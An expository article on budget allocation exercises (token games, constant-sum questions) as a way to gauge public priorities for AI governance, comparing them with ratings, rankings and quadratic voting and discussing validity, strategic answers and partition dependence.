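# Budget allocation exercises as a way to learn the public's priorities for AI governance

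## What is a budget allocation exercise, and what does it measure?

A budget allocation exercise asks a person to divide a fixed total of tokens, points or money among a list of options. The total is usually 100, so one token stands for one per cent, and every token counts the same wherever the participant puts it. Survey researchers also call the task a constant-sum question, and organisers of public consultations sometimes call it a token game. Unlike most survey questions, it requires a participant who wants to give more to one option to give less to another.

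Researchers use budget allocation exercises because ordinary survey questions let people favour everything. In *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment*, Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale blame the survey, arguing that a person who asks for high spending and low taxes is not being irrational if no question made the two compete. Yeh (1998), in *How People Evaluate Budget Priorities*, makes the same complaint about the usual "wish list" of spending questions, which Yeh says measures desires.

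The same difficulty arises in AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions through which people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, encountered it when testing AI agents that negotiate on behalf of individuals. When the agents drafted written rules, they agreed at the earliest round the procedure allowed, and the simulated people they represented were readily satisfied. So the researchers had the agents divide 100% of a budget among four priorities, and outcomes began to vary. Because language models played the people, the test illustrates how a budget constraint works but provides little evidence about the public.

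Whether the budget constraint is worth imposing depends on how accurately the resulting numbers reflect what people care about and how hard those numbers are to distort deliberately.

### Origins

The method began in psychology. In 1947 Milton Metfessel proposed that a judge comparing two things should split 100 points between them, so that a split of 75 to 25 would mean one had three times as much of some quality as the other. Andrew Comrey built a scaling procedure on the idea in 1950, and by the end of that decade psychologists were using this constant-sum method to measure things like the force of adverbs.

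Political scientists took up the budget allocation exercise in the 1970s as the "budget pie", in which a respondent divides a circle representing a public budget into slices. Terry Clark's article "Can You Cut a Budget Pie?" appeared in 1974, and in 1976 John McIver and Elinor Ostrom published "Using Budget Pies to Reveal Preferences", an early attempt to validate the instrument. Other researchers handed out play money. A project on solar power for the US Department of Energy had people divide a "budget dollar" among seven possible areas of research and development, which extended the technique from municipal services to technology policy.

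A later type of budget allocation exercise developed from contingent valuation, a method in which economists describe a hypothetical change, such as a cleaner river, and find out what people would pay for it. Soguel, Caperchione and Cohen (2020), in *Allocating government budgets according to citizen preferences*, kept the hypothetical scenario but had people divide the entire government budget instead of stating what they would pay. They call this contingent allocation. Their 428 respondents in Greece, Italy and Switzerland, many of them civil servants or master's students, divided 100 units among ten functions of government. On average, they gave education 16.3 units, health 16.0 and defence 6.3.

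### One question in four formats

One topic Anthis and colleagues used was how to protect computer systems from AI-assisted attacks. They listed four priorities: *defense* (using AI to secure phones, computers and other systems), *tools* (giving people stronger AI tools to protect themselves), *standards* (certifying that companies' AI meets cybersecurity standards) and *liability* (making companies pay when attackers use their AI). An organiser could ask the public about these priorities in at least four ways.

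Suppose that two participants, Ana and Ben, answer all four versions. The numbers run in the order defense, tools, standards, liability.

| Format | What the participant does | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each priority from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 4 |
| Ranking | Puts the priorities in order | Defense, tools, standards, liability | Liability last; no real order among the rest |
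| K-approval ballot, K = 2 | Selects up to two priorities, without weighting them | Defense and tools | Any two of defense, tools and standards |
| Budget allocation | Divides 100 tokens | 55, 25, 15, 5 | 30, 30, 30, 10 |

Ana and Ben give identical answers on the rating scale. The ranking shows Ana's order of priorities, but Ben has to invent one, and a reader couldn't tell her strong preference from his arbitrary one. With two approvals each, they may well submit identical ballots, and with three they certainly would. Only the tokens show that Ana wants more than half the budget spent on one item.

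Anthis and colleagues measure the gap between two budgets by adding up the absolute differences and halving the sum. For Ana and Ben, that gives (25 + 5 + 15 + 5) / 2 = 25, which means a quarter of the budget would have to move to turn Ana's division into Ben's.

Token allocations also lose information. If Carla rates all four priorities 5 and Dev rates all four 1, both will probably allocate 25 tokens to each, even though Carla thinks cybersecurity policy is urgent and Dev thinks it is a waste of time. A constant-sum answer contains only relative information, since the total is fixed and any three of the numbers determine the fourth. An organiser who wants to know whether people care about a subject at all needs a rating as well.

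The amounts people allocate are also only approximate. In the study by Soguel and colleagues, respondents divided 100 units among ten functions, and 57% of the 4,280 resulting figures were exactly 5, 10 or 15. The number 10 alone accounted for 26%, while 9 and 11 were rare. Soguel and colleagues attribute this to rounding, because people gave their clear favourites more than 10 and their least favourites less. But 10 is also the equal share, so some of those tens may come from people who had no view on a function and left it at the average.

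Several other formats are similar to these four. In a pairwise comparison, participants see two options at a time and state which matters more, and by how much. In best-worst scaling, they pick the most and least important options from a small set, then repeat this with other sets. In conjoint analysis, Yeh's method, participants judge whole packages that differ in several respects, and the researcher infers from their judgements how much each part mattered.

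In some formats, such as the knapsack ballot, each option has a cost, and voters select projects whose total cost fits the available budget. Cities use these ballots in participatory budgeting, where residents propose and vote on projects to be funded from part of a public budget. In quadratic voting, each voter has a fixed budget of credits, and casting n votes on one option uses n² credits, so 4 votes use 16.

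A deliberative poll differs from all of these methods because it specifies the conditions under which people answer, but not the question format. A random sample of people answers questions before and after a balanced briefing and moderated discussion. The organisers could ask them to rate options, rank them or divide tokens among them.

*Implementation of an Alzheimer's Disease Blood Test* describes the simple constant-sum question as taking ranking one step further, by having people attach a number of points to each choice. In that survey, specialists divided 10 coins among different parts of a test result to show how much they valued each one. Ten coins are easier to handle than 100 tokens but give a coarser answer, so Ana could not have used them to express a split of 55, 25, 15 and 5.

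### Importance, total spending and the next unit of money

When Ana puts 55 tokens on defense, she might mean that defense is the most important of the four, that it should get 55% of all the money, or that it should get 55% of any *new* money. A person can believe one of these without believing the others.

How important people think a priority is can differ from how much they want to spend on it, because some priorities cost less than others. Ana might think liability is the most important priority and still want to spend almost nothing on it, since passing a law that makes companies pay for damage costs a government far less than securing its computers. Two of the four cybersecurity priorities, liability and standards, are mainly rules, so tokens placed on them make more sense as votes for importance than as a spending plan.

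How people would divide a total budget can differ from how they would divide new money, because some things already have enough. Suppose a government spends 100 million on the four priorities, with 80 million on defense, 10 million on tools, 5 million on standards and 5 million on liability. Eva thinks defense matters most and would ideally give it 60% of the total. The government then finds another 10 million. Defense already has more than the 66 million Eva would give it from the new total of 110 million, so she splits the 10 million among the other three. If the organiser reports only her answer about the new money, defense looks like her lowest priority.

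Real questionnaires often don't separate the three. Soguel and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that they controlled all public money, then told them that the units given to a function "must correspond to the importance—in other words, the utility" of the state's role in it. They then compared the answers with real budgets. Social protection, which covers pensions and benefits, received 12.2 units, compared with 39.8% of actual spending. Housing and community amenities received 8.2 units, compared with 0.7% of spending. If these answers were treated as a spending plan, they would cut social protection by more than two-thirds and multiply the housing budget almost twelvefold.

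Soguel and colleagues consider whether citizens really disagree with their governments this much, or whether respondents failed to think through the consequences. Another possibility is that respondents followed the instructions and reported how important they considered each area. Pensions are expensive because there are many pensioners, but someone dividing 100 units by importance has no reason to account for that.

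Barnes and colleagues avoid the confusion by asking only about changes. They showed people in the UK how the government currently spends their taxes, alongside a proposal that changed three spending categories and sometimes the tax level, with the changes always balancing. Each respondent chose between the proposal and the status quo. This is a choice experiment, not a token game, but token games can also be about changes. In an Australian one, members of the public acted as health planners and divided a fixed additional sum. Answers about changes can guide the next budget, but, as Eva's case shows, they do not reveal what a person thinks is most important.

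None of these versions measures how large people think the total should be. *A dynamic method of citizen preference revelation* distinguishes between having citizens choose levels of public services within the government's actual budget and finding out what they would pay for their own share of the cost. Dividing 100 tokens is an exercise of the first kind. Someone who thinks a government should spend ten times as much on AI safety, or nothing, cannot express this in tokens unless the organiser adds an option for it.

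### Tests of validity

Validity is how well an answer reflects what the person cares about. Psychologists who ask people to judge how heavy objects are can check the answers on a scale, but nobody can check priorities this way. In *Does technique matter*, a comparison of ways to weight criteria in health-care decisions, van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014) note that no measure of a criterion's "true" weight exists. Researchers have to use indirect tests instead, and they rely mainly on three.

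*Stability on repetition* is the most basic test. If Ana gives defense 55 tokens today and 20 next month, and nothing has happened in between, neither number is very reliable. Stability alone proves little, since a person can repeat the same misunderstanding.

*Agreement with other measures* is easier to test but harder to interpret. Van Til and colleagues had 60 students weight the same 14 criteria using two methods each. All of them rated the criteria on a five-point scale, and for 15 students the other method involved dividing 100 points among the criteria. The group averages from points and ratings had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, but the average correlation within individuals was only 0.50.

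Another 15 students used the five-point scale both times, with the criteria arranged in a hierarchy on one occasion. Their answers agreed hardly any better than those of the students who changed formats: 0.83 for the group averages and 0.53 within individuals. Rearranging the list disturbed answers about as much as changing the format did, and the allocation version used the hierarchy too, so the comparison doesn't establish that tokens and ratings measure different things in individuals. With 15 people in each group these figures are rough, but they show why researchers need to check how stable answers are within each format before comparing formats. Under the standard statistical model of random error, two questions that each correlate at 0.6 with themselves on repetition cannot be expected to correlate above 0.6 with each other, even if both measure the same preference.

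The gap between 0.83 and 0.50 also matters for how an organiser uses the results. Individual errors partly cancel in an average, so a format can describe a population well enough even if it is too noisy to describe an individual like Ana.

The most demanding test is *prediction of behaviour*, which is whether the allocation predicts what a person does when the choice requires a sacrifice, such as giving away real money. Researchers often use a weaker test. Barnes and colleagues used their choice experiment to estimate the budget changes that the average respondent would prefer, then offered those changes to people in a second survey. They set the standard for success in advance. More people backed the changes than backed the status quo, though by a smaller margin than the model had predicted, and the researchers call the result a "moderate success". This was a serious check because the prediction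 could have failed, but it only tested whether one survey could predict another, and no respondent in either paid anything.

A weaker check is whether answers vary systematically with respondents' characteristics. In the survey by Soguel and colleagues, characteristics such as country, age and political position explained between 6% and 20% of the variation in the allocation to each function. This rules out pure guesswork but doesn't show that the answers are spending preferences, because they would also vary systematically if people took the question to be about importance.

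No format has done best on all these tests. Ryan and colleagues reviewed the techniques for finding out what the public wants from health care and concluded that "there is no single, best method to gain public opinion" (quoted in *What attributes should be included in a discrete choice experiment*).

### Three sources of manipulation

An answer can stop being a valid measure of a participant's preferences once something depends on it. The most familiar problem is exaggeration. Suppose Ana is one of ten people whose allocations an organiser will average. She wants 55% for defense but expects the others to neglect it, so she reports 100%. The group's average for defense is then 4.5 percentage points higher than if she had reported 55%. Reporting a division other than one's true preference in order to move the group result is called strategic allocation.

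How much Ana gains depends on the aggregation rule, the method for combining individual answers into a group result. If the organiser uses the median (the middle answer) for defense and Ana's honest answer of 55 is already above it, answering 100 instead won't change the result. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, given stated assumptions about what participants want.

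The fixed total discourages exaggeration in a way that ratings do not. A participant rating options can give a 5 to every one they favour, but Ana's 100 tokens on defense leave nothing for tools or standards, which she also values. The fixed total does not discourage exaggeration by participants who care about only one option, and they are the people most likely to come to a consultation with the backing of a campaign.

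An *organised or fake group*, such as a company, a movement or one person with many accounts, can submit hundreds of matching allocations, and each may sincerely report what its author wants. Strategyproof rules don't prevent this, because they only stop individuals from gaining by lying. A group that controls 51 of 101 answers controls the median. The defence is to control who answers, by drawing a random sample or checking identities. Organisers also have to decide what counts as abuse, since it is ordinary in a democracy for a charity to urge its members to take part.

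The *organiser who shapes the question* can skew the result without any false answers, and without meaning to mislead, by choosing which options appear, how broad each one is, what the descriptions promise and whether participants see current spending first. Anthis and colleagues explain that they worded their four priorities partly so that simulated participants would spread the budget roughly evenly across them. This made sense for an experiment on disagreement, because a clear favourite would have left little to argue about. But if a government used the same list and published an even split as the public's verdict, that split would partly reflect how the options were worded.

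## Do allocations reveal what people care about better than ratings do?

If a format captures what people care about, their answers should help to predict who will donate to a cause, write to a politician or punish someone they disagree with. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested three formats this way by randomly assigning each of 3,551 US adults, from a panel designed to represent the population, to one of them. One format was quadratic voting, but none gave people tokens that all counted equally, so the results apply only partly to token games.

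### Predicting donations, letters and punishment

All respondents gave their opinions on the same ten proposals, including stricter gun laws, a wall on the Mexican border, a $15 minimum wage and a near-total ban on abortion. They did so in one of these formats:

- *Plain rating.* Respondents stated whether they favoured or opposed each proposal, and whether they did so a great deal, moderately or a little. This gave a scale from −3 to +3.
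- *Rating with importance.* Respondents answered the same questions and also scored each issue's personal importance from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the two answers, so someone who moderately favoured a proposal (+2) and scored its importance at 4 got +8.
- *Quadratic voting.* Respondents had 100 credits with which to buy votes for or against the proposals. Three votes on one proposal cost 9 credits and ten cost all 100. They could leave credits unspent.

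The researchers then gave respondents several chances to act on their opinions. They entered everyone in a lottery in which 40 people would win $100, and asked how much of a win each person would donate to one of four advocacy groups, which were for or against gun control or immigration, and how much they would keep. With about 4,000 people in the draw, promising $50 cost a respondent about 50 cents on average, so each person had only a small amount at stake. The groups received nothing, because rules barred the researchers from spending tax-exempt funds on politics. The winners got the full $100, but respondents didn't know this would happen when they chose.

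Four months later, the researchers surveyed some of the same people again and received 1,569 responses. They invited respondents to write to their senators about two real bills, one on abortion and one on the minimum wage, and measured effort by the length of what they wrote. The text averaged 59 characters on abortion and 76 on the minimum wage, about one short sentence each.

In the punishment task, respondents decided how much of a possible $100 prize to give to a stranger, whom the researchers described as a political independent. They then learned that the stranger had donated to one group that favoured immigration and another that opposed gun control, and they could change their gift. (No such person could have existed, since each respondent could donate to only one group.) Few respondents agreed with the stranger on both issues, so most had one reason to reward the stranger and one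 to punish. For example, someone who strongly supported gun control and only mildly opposed the wall would be expected to take money away.

To compare the formats, Cavaillé and colleagues rescaled every answer to run from 0 (strongest opposition) to 1 (strongest support) and fitted a straight line relating answers to behaviour. The slope of the line is the predicted difference in behaviour between people at the two ends of the scale, so a steeper slope means the format better separates people who act from people who don't. For the letters, they used the strength of an opinion, whatever its direction, because people on either side could write. For the punishment task, they used the difference between a person's answers on gun control and on the wall.

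The table shows how much steeper the slopes were than those for plain ratings. The estimates come from a model in which Cavaillé and colleagues analysed the tasks from each wave together. Differences are measured in standard deviations of the behaviour, and one standard deviation of gun donations was $33.50. Standard errors are in brackets. Researchers conventionally treat a difference of about twice its standard error or more as unlikely to be due to chance.

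| Behaviour | Quadratic voting minus plain rating | Rating with importance minus plain rating |
|---|---|---|
| Donation, gun control | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.20 (0.10) |
| Donation, immigration | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.19 (0.10) |
| Letter, minimum wage | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.08 (0.19) |
| Letter, abortion | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.17) |
| Punishment, in dollars | 0.46 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.33) |
| Punishment, as a share of the original gift | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.38 (0.33) |

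Quadratic voting clearly predicted donations better than plain ratings did. The predicted donation gap between the strongest supporters and opponents of gun control was about $20 wider with quadratic voting than with ratings, and the gap on immigration was about $11 wider. The later tasks had fewer participants and less certain results. Quadratic voting did better on the abortion letters and on one of the two measures of punishment, but had no visible advantage on the minimum-wage letters.

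The importance question probably adds something to plain ratings, but the evidence is less clear. In their main analysis, Cavaillé and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ratings with importance and plain ratings on any of the six outcomes. However, all six estimates in the table favour ratings with importance, as does a joint test of the two donation tasks (p = 0.005). Quadratic voting did better than ratings with importance in a joint test of the donation tasks, mostly because of gun control, but there was no detectable difference between the two in the second wave.

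The slope is a flawed measure because a budget can make it steeper without adding any information. Suppose half of the respondents favour gun control, half oppose it, and everyone donates $20 to their own side. On the rating scale they all choose "a great deal", which places them at 0 or 1 and gives a slope of $40. In quadratic voting, they spread their credits evenly and buy three votes on each of the ten issues, for 90 credits. Cavaillé and colleagues set the ends of the quadratic scale at seven votes, so three votes place these people at about 0.29 or 0.71. A line through the same donations, extended to the ends of the scale, now has a slope of about $93, even though the votes contain no information that the ratings lacked.

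This arithmetic may explain part of quadratic voting's lead, but probably not all of it. Everyone in the example casts the same number of votes, whereas in the actual data people who cast more votes on gun control donated more on average. Cavaillé and colleagues also acknowledge that noise increased along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed roughly stable.

Quadratic voting also had drawbacks. About 6% of respondents assigned to it dropped out, compared with 1% in the other formats. Dropouts and duplicates together removed 10% of its data, compared with 4% for the others. Respondents needed a 90-second video to learn the method, but then took about as long as people who answered the ratings with importance. The researchers found no sign that those who quit differed in party or ideology. A public consultation should still worry about losing people who find the format confusing,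 since they may differ in ways that nobody has measured.

Better measurement doesn't necessarily change decisions either. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias report a pilot in Brisbane, Australia, in which city councillors received residents' views on ten issues, collected through either quadratic voting or ratings. The councillors' votes tracked residents' preferences about equally well in both groups, with slopes of 0.74 for quadratic voting and 0.71 for ratings. The pilot had fewer than 30 councillors, so it could have missed a modest effect. The councillors may also have voted with their parties regardless of the survey results.

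### Bunching at the top of the scale

Cavaillé and colleagues think quadratic voting does well mainly because it breaks up bunching, where many people who care to different degrees choose the same extreme answer. Suppose 100 people all favour gun control "a great deal". Forty of them care enough to donate $50. The other sixty choose that answer because their party supports gun control, and they donate nothing. The average donation in the top category is $20, and the rating can't separate the two groups. If votes cost credits, the sixty have a reason to save theirs for issues they care about more. Those who cast the most votes on gun control will then mostly be from the forty, so their average donation will be closer to $50.

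The survey also provides some evidence for this that doesn't depend on donations. On the rating scale, nearly everyone strongly favoured equal pay for women and men, so women's and men's ratings barely differed. In quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes they gave to equal pay. The share of people who had young children or planned to have a child rose similarly with votes for paid parental leave. People with more at stake presumably care more, so these patterns suggest that the extra votes reflected how much people cared. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) reports an earlier experiment that also assigned people at random to quadratic voting or ratings. It concluded that quadratic voting gave a clearer measure of the preferences of the most intensely motivated respondents, and found no difference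 in dropout between the two methods.

The benefit may be smaller for AI governance. Cavaillé and colleagues expect bunching to be worst on highly politicised issues, where people repeat their party's position, and suggest that ratings plus a question about importance might be enough elsewhere. But ratings can bunch without party loyalty. Ana and Ben both rated nearly every cybersecurity priority highly because all four sounded worthwhile. A budget would still separate the two, but by drawing out finer distinctions between priorities they both sincerely support, and it's less clear that such distinctions predict what anyone would do.

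Budget allocations can also bunch at particular values, as the many answers of ten in the study by Soguel and colleagues suggest. An equal split can hide a respondent's lack of opinion as easily as top ratings can hide a partisan's priorities.

### From quadratic votes to equal-price tokens

A token game has the fixed total of quadratic voting but not its prices. The last of Ana's 55 tokens on defense costs her the same as the first. In quadratic voting, her first vote on defense would cost 1 credit and her tenth would cost 19, so even a sincere participant has a reason to spread votes around. (The rising price also changes what participants can gain by exaggerating.)

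Tokens also give people no way to vote against something. Someone who believes liability rules would do harm and someone who has never thought about them will both give liability zero tokens. The slopes for donations run from strong opposition to strong support, so they partly measure which side a person is on. An organiser who used tokens would need a separate question to learn this.

Respondents in the experiment could also leave credits unspent if they cared little about any of the ten proposals, whereas participants in the usual token game must allocate all 100 tokens.

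Cavaillé and colleagues don't know whether quadratic voting worked because people had to consider the issues together or because each extra vote on an issue used more of their budget than the last. They suggest that researchers compare it with a version in which every vote uses the same amount. The closest thing to this comparison comes from Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), a research group at the University of Illinois, which ran its experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

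In the group's first experiment, participants used either quadratic voting or ratings to give their views on spending for various social causes. They then stated how they would share a possible $35 lottery prize among charities for those causes, keeping whatever they liked. The quadratic votes matched the donations significantly better than the ratings did, and medium and large credit budgets worked better than small ones. A later experiment tested a fixed budget without rising vote prices, and rising prices without a budget. Neither produced results significantly different from ratings.

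Crowd Dynamics Lab concludes that both the budget and the rising prices are necessary. That goes further than the evidence, since failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists. The group also calls the result preliminary and gives no figures for it. It reports only comparisons with ratings, but showing that equal prices are worse than quadratic ones would require comparing those two formats directly.

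The result is still discouraging for token games. Dividing $35 among charities is much like dividing tokens among causes, so this test should have favoured votes that each use the same number of tokens. There is good evidence that a budget combined with quadratic voting can predict behaviour better than ratings, but so far no comparable evidence for a budget alone.

### Points and ratings in decision analysis

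Equal-price points have a longer record in decision analysis, where researchers help people make complicated choices by weighting the criteria that matter to them, such as a car's price and safety. These researchers call their version of a token game, usually with 100 points, *point allocation*, and they call ratings *direct rating*. The two can be compared by rescaling the ratings to add up to 100, as *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2013) describes. Most of this work is about weights for a choice, not public policy, but the task is almost the same.

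In *Judging Relative Importance*, Doyle, Green and Bottomley (1997) reported from a series of experiments that rating criteria and allocating points among them are not equivalent. According to *Elicitation and Context Effects in Judgments*, when a person's scores are arranged from the most to the least important criterion, ratings fall in a nearly straight line, while allocated points fall steeply at first and then level off.

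Suppose someone rates five criteria 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Rescaled to total 100, these ratings become 33, 27, 20, 13 and 7. Asked to divide 100 points among the same criteria, that person might give 45, 25, 14, 9 and 7. The order is the same, but the top criterion gets a third of the total in the ratings and almost half in the allocation. If an organiser announced that the public wanted 45% of a budget to go to one priority, a good part of that figure would come from the format.

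It's hard to tell which set of numbers is right, because a rating scale isn't designed to show what share of a budget something should get. *Elicitation and Context Effects in Judgments* attributes the difference to the way point allocation makes people think in terms of a fixed sum, and adds that some problems, including budgets, already have one. That favours point allocation when the organiser has an actual budget to divide. The argument is much weaker when the options are rules, such as certification standards, that a government could adopt all at once.

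Ratings have been more reliable than allocations, meaning that people's answers change less when they repeat the exercise. Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000) found this when they compared the two methods in *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*. In *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, Bottomley and Doyle (2001) call direct rating the "champion" of the earlier comparison and test it against two new methods that, unlike allocation, have no fixed total. In one, people give the most important criterion 100 and score the others relative to it. In the other, they give the least important criterion 10 and work upwards.

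The fixed total may itself make allocations less repeatable than ratings. Ana can change her rating of defense from one week to the next without changing her other ratings. But if she gives defense 10 more tokens, she has to take 10 from somewhere else, so one small change of mind alters at least two numbers. This matters most if an organiser wants to know Ana's own priorities, since individual errors partly cancel in a group average.

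Reliability can also make ratings look better than they are. A person who rates everything a 5 today and again next month is perfectly consistent, but the answers contain no information about priorities. An organiser who chose a format on reliability alone could end up with the bunched ratings that budgets are supposed to prevent.

Other methods of weighting disagree with each other too. In an internet experiment, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had each participant make up a decision's options and criteria, then use five weighting methods, including a direct one. With all five, participants give numbers for how much more one criterion matters than another, so in theory the weights should be the same. Earlier studies had found that they differ, and Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute the differences to the methods themselves. The weights people give therefore depend on how they are asked, and comparing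 tokens with ratings is one case of this general problem.

### Importance, quality and changes in spending

Combining tokens with ratings can make the tokens more informative. Nollenberger, Maher and colleagues (2012) did this in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, in *Budget priorities and community perceptions of service quality and importance*. They asked residents how they would allocate a large increase in the city's budget and a large reduction, then examined how the answers related to residents' opinions of the quality and importance of city services.

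Suppose a resident considers the fire service vital and already excellent, and the roads less important but in terrible condition. She might put all of the new money into roads, and that answer, like Eva's, would hide her top priority. Her ratings would show it, and so would her answer about the reduction, in which she would protect the fire service from any cuts.

The Oshkosh design would be harder to use for AI governance. Residents can judge the condition of the roads they drive on, but few people can know how well their government checks the security of AI systems. The public's ratings of quality might reflect trust in the government more than knowledge of the service.

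Allocations also don't show how people would respond if costs changed. In *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) had nearly 1,000 high-level Pakistani officials choose their top two priorities from a list of nine and divide resources between them, while varying the price of moving resources from one to the other. The officials' choices were generally consistent with each pursuing a stable goal, but they differed greatly in how they traded off their two priorities. At the extremes, some treated them as perfect complements, meaning that one was of little use without the other, while others treated them as perfect substitutes and cared only about getting the most for the money.

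An ordinary token game would not show whether someone sees two priorities as complements or substitutes. Two officials might both split 100 tokens evenly between schools and clinics when the two cost the same. If clinics then became twice as expensive, the official who saw them as complements would give clinics about 67 tokens to keep the two in balance, while the one who saw them as substitutes would move everything to schools. The experiment is encouraging evidence that people can make coherent budget trade-offs, though the participants were senior officials comparing only two priorities they had picked themselves.

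Researchers can also check whether participants stand by their own allocations. In the polls for *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), participants stated their ideal division of a national or city budget and then chose one budget from each of several pairs. Two pairs included the participant's own ideal, and the researchers excluded people who failed to choose it, suspecting that they had answered at random or misread the question. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how people compare budgets, but would be a mistake in a test of validity, because some may have been paying attention and not wanted the budget they had described a few minutes earlier.

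### Arbitrary cuts and mental effort

A tight budget can add errors that ratings don't, because it forces respondents to make cuts. Cavaillé and colleagues warn that respondents who run out of credits may choose at random which issue to take votes from. Suppose Ben's first attempt at the cybersecurity question is 40, 40, 40 and 10, which is 30 tokens over budget. If he takes 10 from each of the first three, they stay equal. If he is in a hurry and takes all 30 from standards because it is the last of the three he sees, his answer becomes 40, 40, 10 and 10, and he appears to have a strong view that he doesn't hold.

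Comparing people's allocations is also risky. Someone who cares passionately about all ten proposals in a quadratic survey can cast only three votes on each. Someone who cares only about gun control, and only mildly, might give it five. Comparing their gun control votes would make the milder person seem to care more. Cavaillé and colleagues point out that ratings have a version of this problem, because people mean different things by "extremely important". With tokens, the fixed total causes the problem, as it did for Carla and Dev, so better wording can't remove it. An organiser may accept this for democratic reasons, since giving everyone 100 tokens also gives them the same total influence on the average.

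Allocating a budget is also tiring. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Identifying Preferences Is Harder Than You Think* (2025) describes quadratic surveys as expressive but mentally demanding, because people have to keep track of their spending when the list of options is long or the budget is large. A smaller budget is easier to track, but in the group's earlier experiments, small budgets matched donations less well. With equal-price tokens, participants don't have to calculate squares, and a running total on the screen can do the addition. But they still have to weigh each option against all the others, and 20 options make 190 possible pairs. Listing fewer options makes the task easier, but then people can't give tokens to the options left out.

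## How much does the list of options shape the result?

The organiser of a budget allocation exercise decides which options to list and how finely to divide them. Rules for AI companies, for example, could be one option or five. People tend to spread their tokens across the options they see, so a subject usually receives more in total when it is split into several options. Psychologists call this partition dependence. It is one kind of menu effect, a change in results caused by which options appear and how the organiser groups or words them.

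A simple model treats each answer as a compromise between what the person wants and an even split over the listed options:

reported share = (1 − w) × preferred share + w × even share

The weight w is 0 for someone who ignores how the list is divided and 1 for someone who gives every line the same amount.

Suppose Fiona wants 40% of a budget to go to rules on how companies use personal data and 60% to limits on government surveillance. Her w is 0.5, so she answers halfway between those shares and an even split. If the list has one option for each subject, she gives company rules 45 tokens and surveillance 55. The organiser then splits company rules into three options, for collecting data, selling it and using it to train AI. An even split over the four options would put 75% on company rules, so Fiona now gives them 57.5 tokens and surveillance 42.5, which reverses the order of her apparent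 priorities even though her opinion hasn't changed.

Just two options for company rules would be enough to produce the reversal, since she would then give them 53.3 tokens. With three options, any w above about 0.29 would produce it.

How the organiser reports the answers matters too. If Fiona values the three company options equally, each gets about 19 tokens. A chart of single options would show surveillance far ahead with 42.5 tokens, while a chart of subjects would show company rules in the lead. Both charts would summarise her answer accurately.

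### Experiments on grouping

*How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment in which people divided a hypothetical donation among one international charity fund and four local ones. Participants who saw all five funds in a single list gave the international fund an average of 21%. Those who first divided the money between international and local funds, then divided the local part among the four, gave the international fund 55%.

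In another experiment, graduate students advised a university on how to divide financial aid among applicants from six family income brackets. Some students saw five brackets up to $75,000 a year and one above it. Others saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The first group gave 95.9% of the aid to families earning up to $75,000, and the second gave them 47.7%.

Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated this experiment with 121 people at Wesleyan University, most of them undergraduates. They chose Wesleyan partly because students there had recently protested about admissions and financial aid, and so might have firm opinions that would resist the effect. The instructions also invited participants to enter 0% or 100% for any bracket. The results were almost the same. Families earning up to $75,000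 received 94.7% with one set of brackets and 49.4% with the other. Students who received financial aid were no less affected.

The researchers then tested whether making it obvious that the brackets were arbitrary would reduce the effect. Another 98 people saw both sets side by side and used the last digit of their student number to find out which one to fill in. They gave the poorer families 93.0% with one set and 51.7% with the other. The gap shrank from 45 points to 41, a difference that could easily be chance.

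*How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* (Bogard, West and Fox, 2026) reports a similar effect when Americans said how their country's wealth should ideally be divided among groups of the population. When the list had five equal groups, participants wanted the richest fifth to have 27% of the wealth. When the list split that fifth into three smaller groups, they wanted it to have 48% in total. The grouping still affected answers in a later experiment, where participants could see how much wealth the richer and poorer halves of the country actually had.

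The table compares these results with an even split across the listed options. The first number in each pair comes from the version of the list that favoured the category.

| Exercise | Category | Even split (%) | Average answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial aid, Fox and colleagues | Families earning up to $75,000 | 83 or 17 | 95.9 or 47.7 |
| Financial aid, Xing and colleagues | Families earning up to $75,000 | 83 or 17 | 94.7 or 49.4 |
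| Financial aid, both sets of brackets visible | Families earning up to $75,000 | 83 or 17 | 93.0 or 51.7 |
| Charities, Fox and colleagues | International fund | 50 or 20 | 55 or 21 |
| Ideal wealth, Bogard and colleagues | Richest fifth | 60 or 20 | 48 or 27 |
| Ideal wealth, Bogard and colleagues | Richest half | 83 or 50 | 68 or 60 |
| Ideal wealth, with real figures for reference | Richest half | 83 or 67 | 73 or 66 |

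The gap between answers ranges from about 25% to slightly over 100% of the gap between even splits. Fiona's w of 0.5 is therefore plausible, but no single value would suit every exercise.

These effects can be far larger than the effect one dishonest participant could have. When Ana exaggerated her support for defense, she moved the average of ten people by 4.5 points. The income brackets moved a whole group's average by about 45 points, even though everyone in it may have answered sincerely.

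Partition dependence may also help explain why respondents in Soguel and colleagues' study gave housing almost as much as social protection, which costs governments far more. Each was one of ten items on the list, so an even split would have given each 10 units. If the list had shown pensions, unemployment benefits and family benefits separately, social protection might well have received more.

### Why people spread their tokens

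One likely reason is fairness. People often start from an equal division and then adjust it for need or merit. Grouping can change what they think they should be fair to. In *Grouping Promotes Equality*, an experiment with hypothetical organ transplants, people allocating organs to individual patients achieved a greater total benefit than those allocating them to groups of patients.

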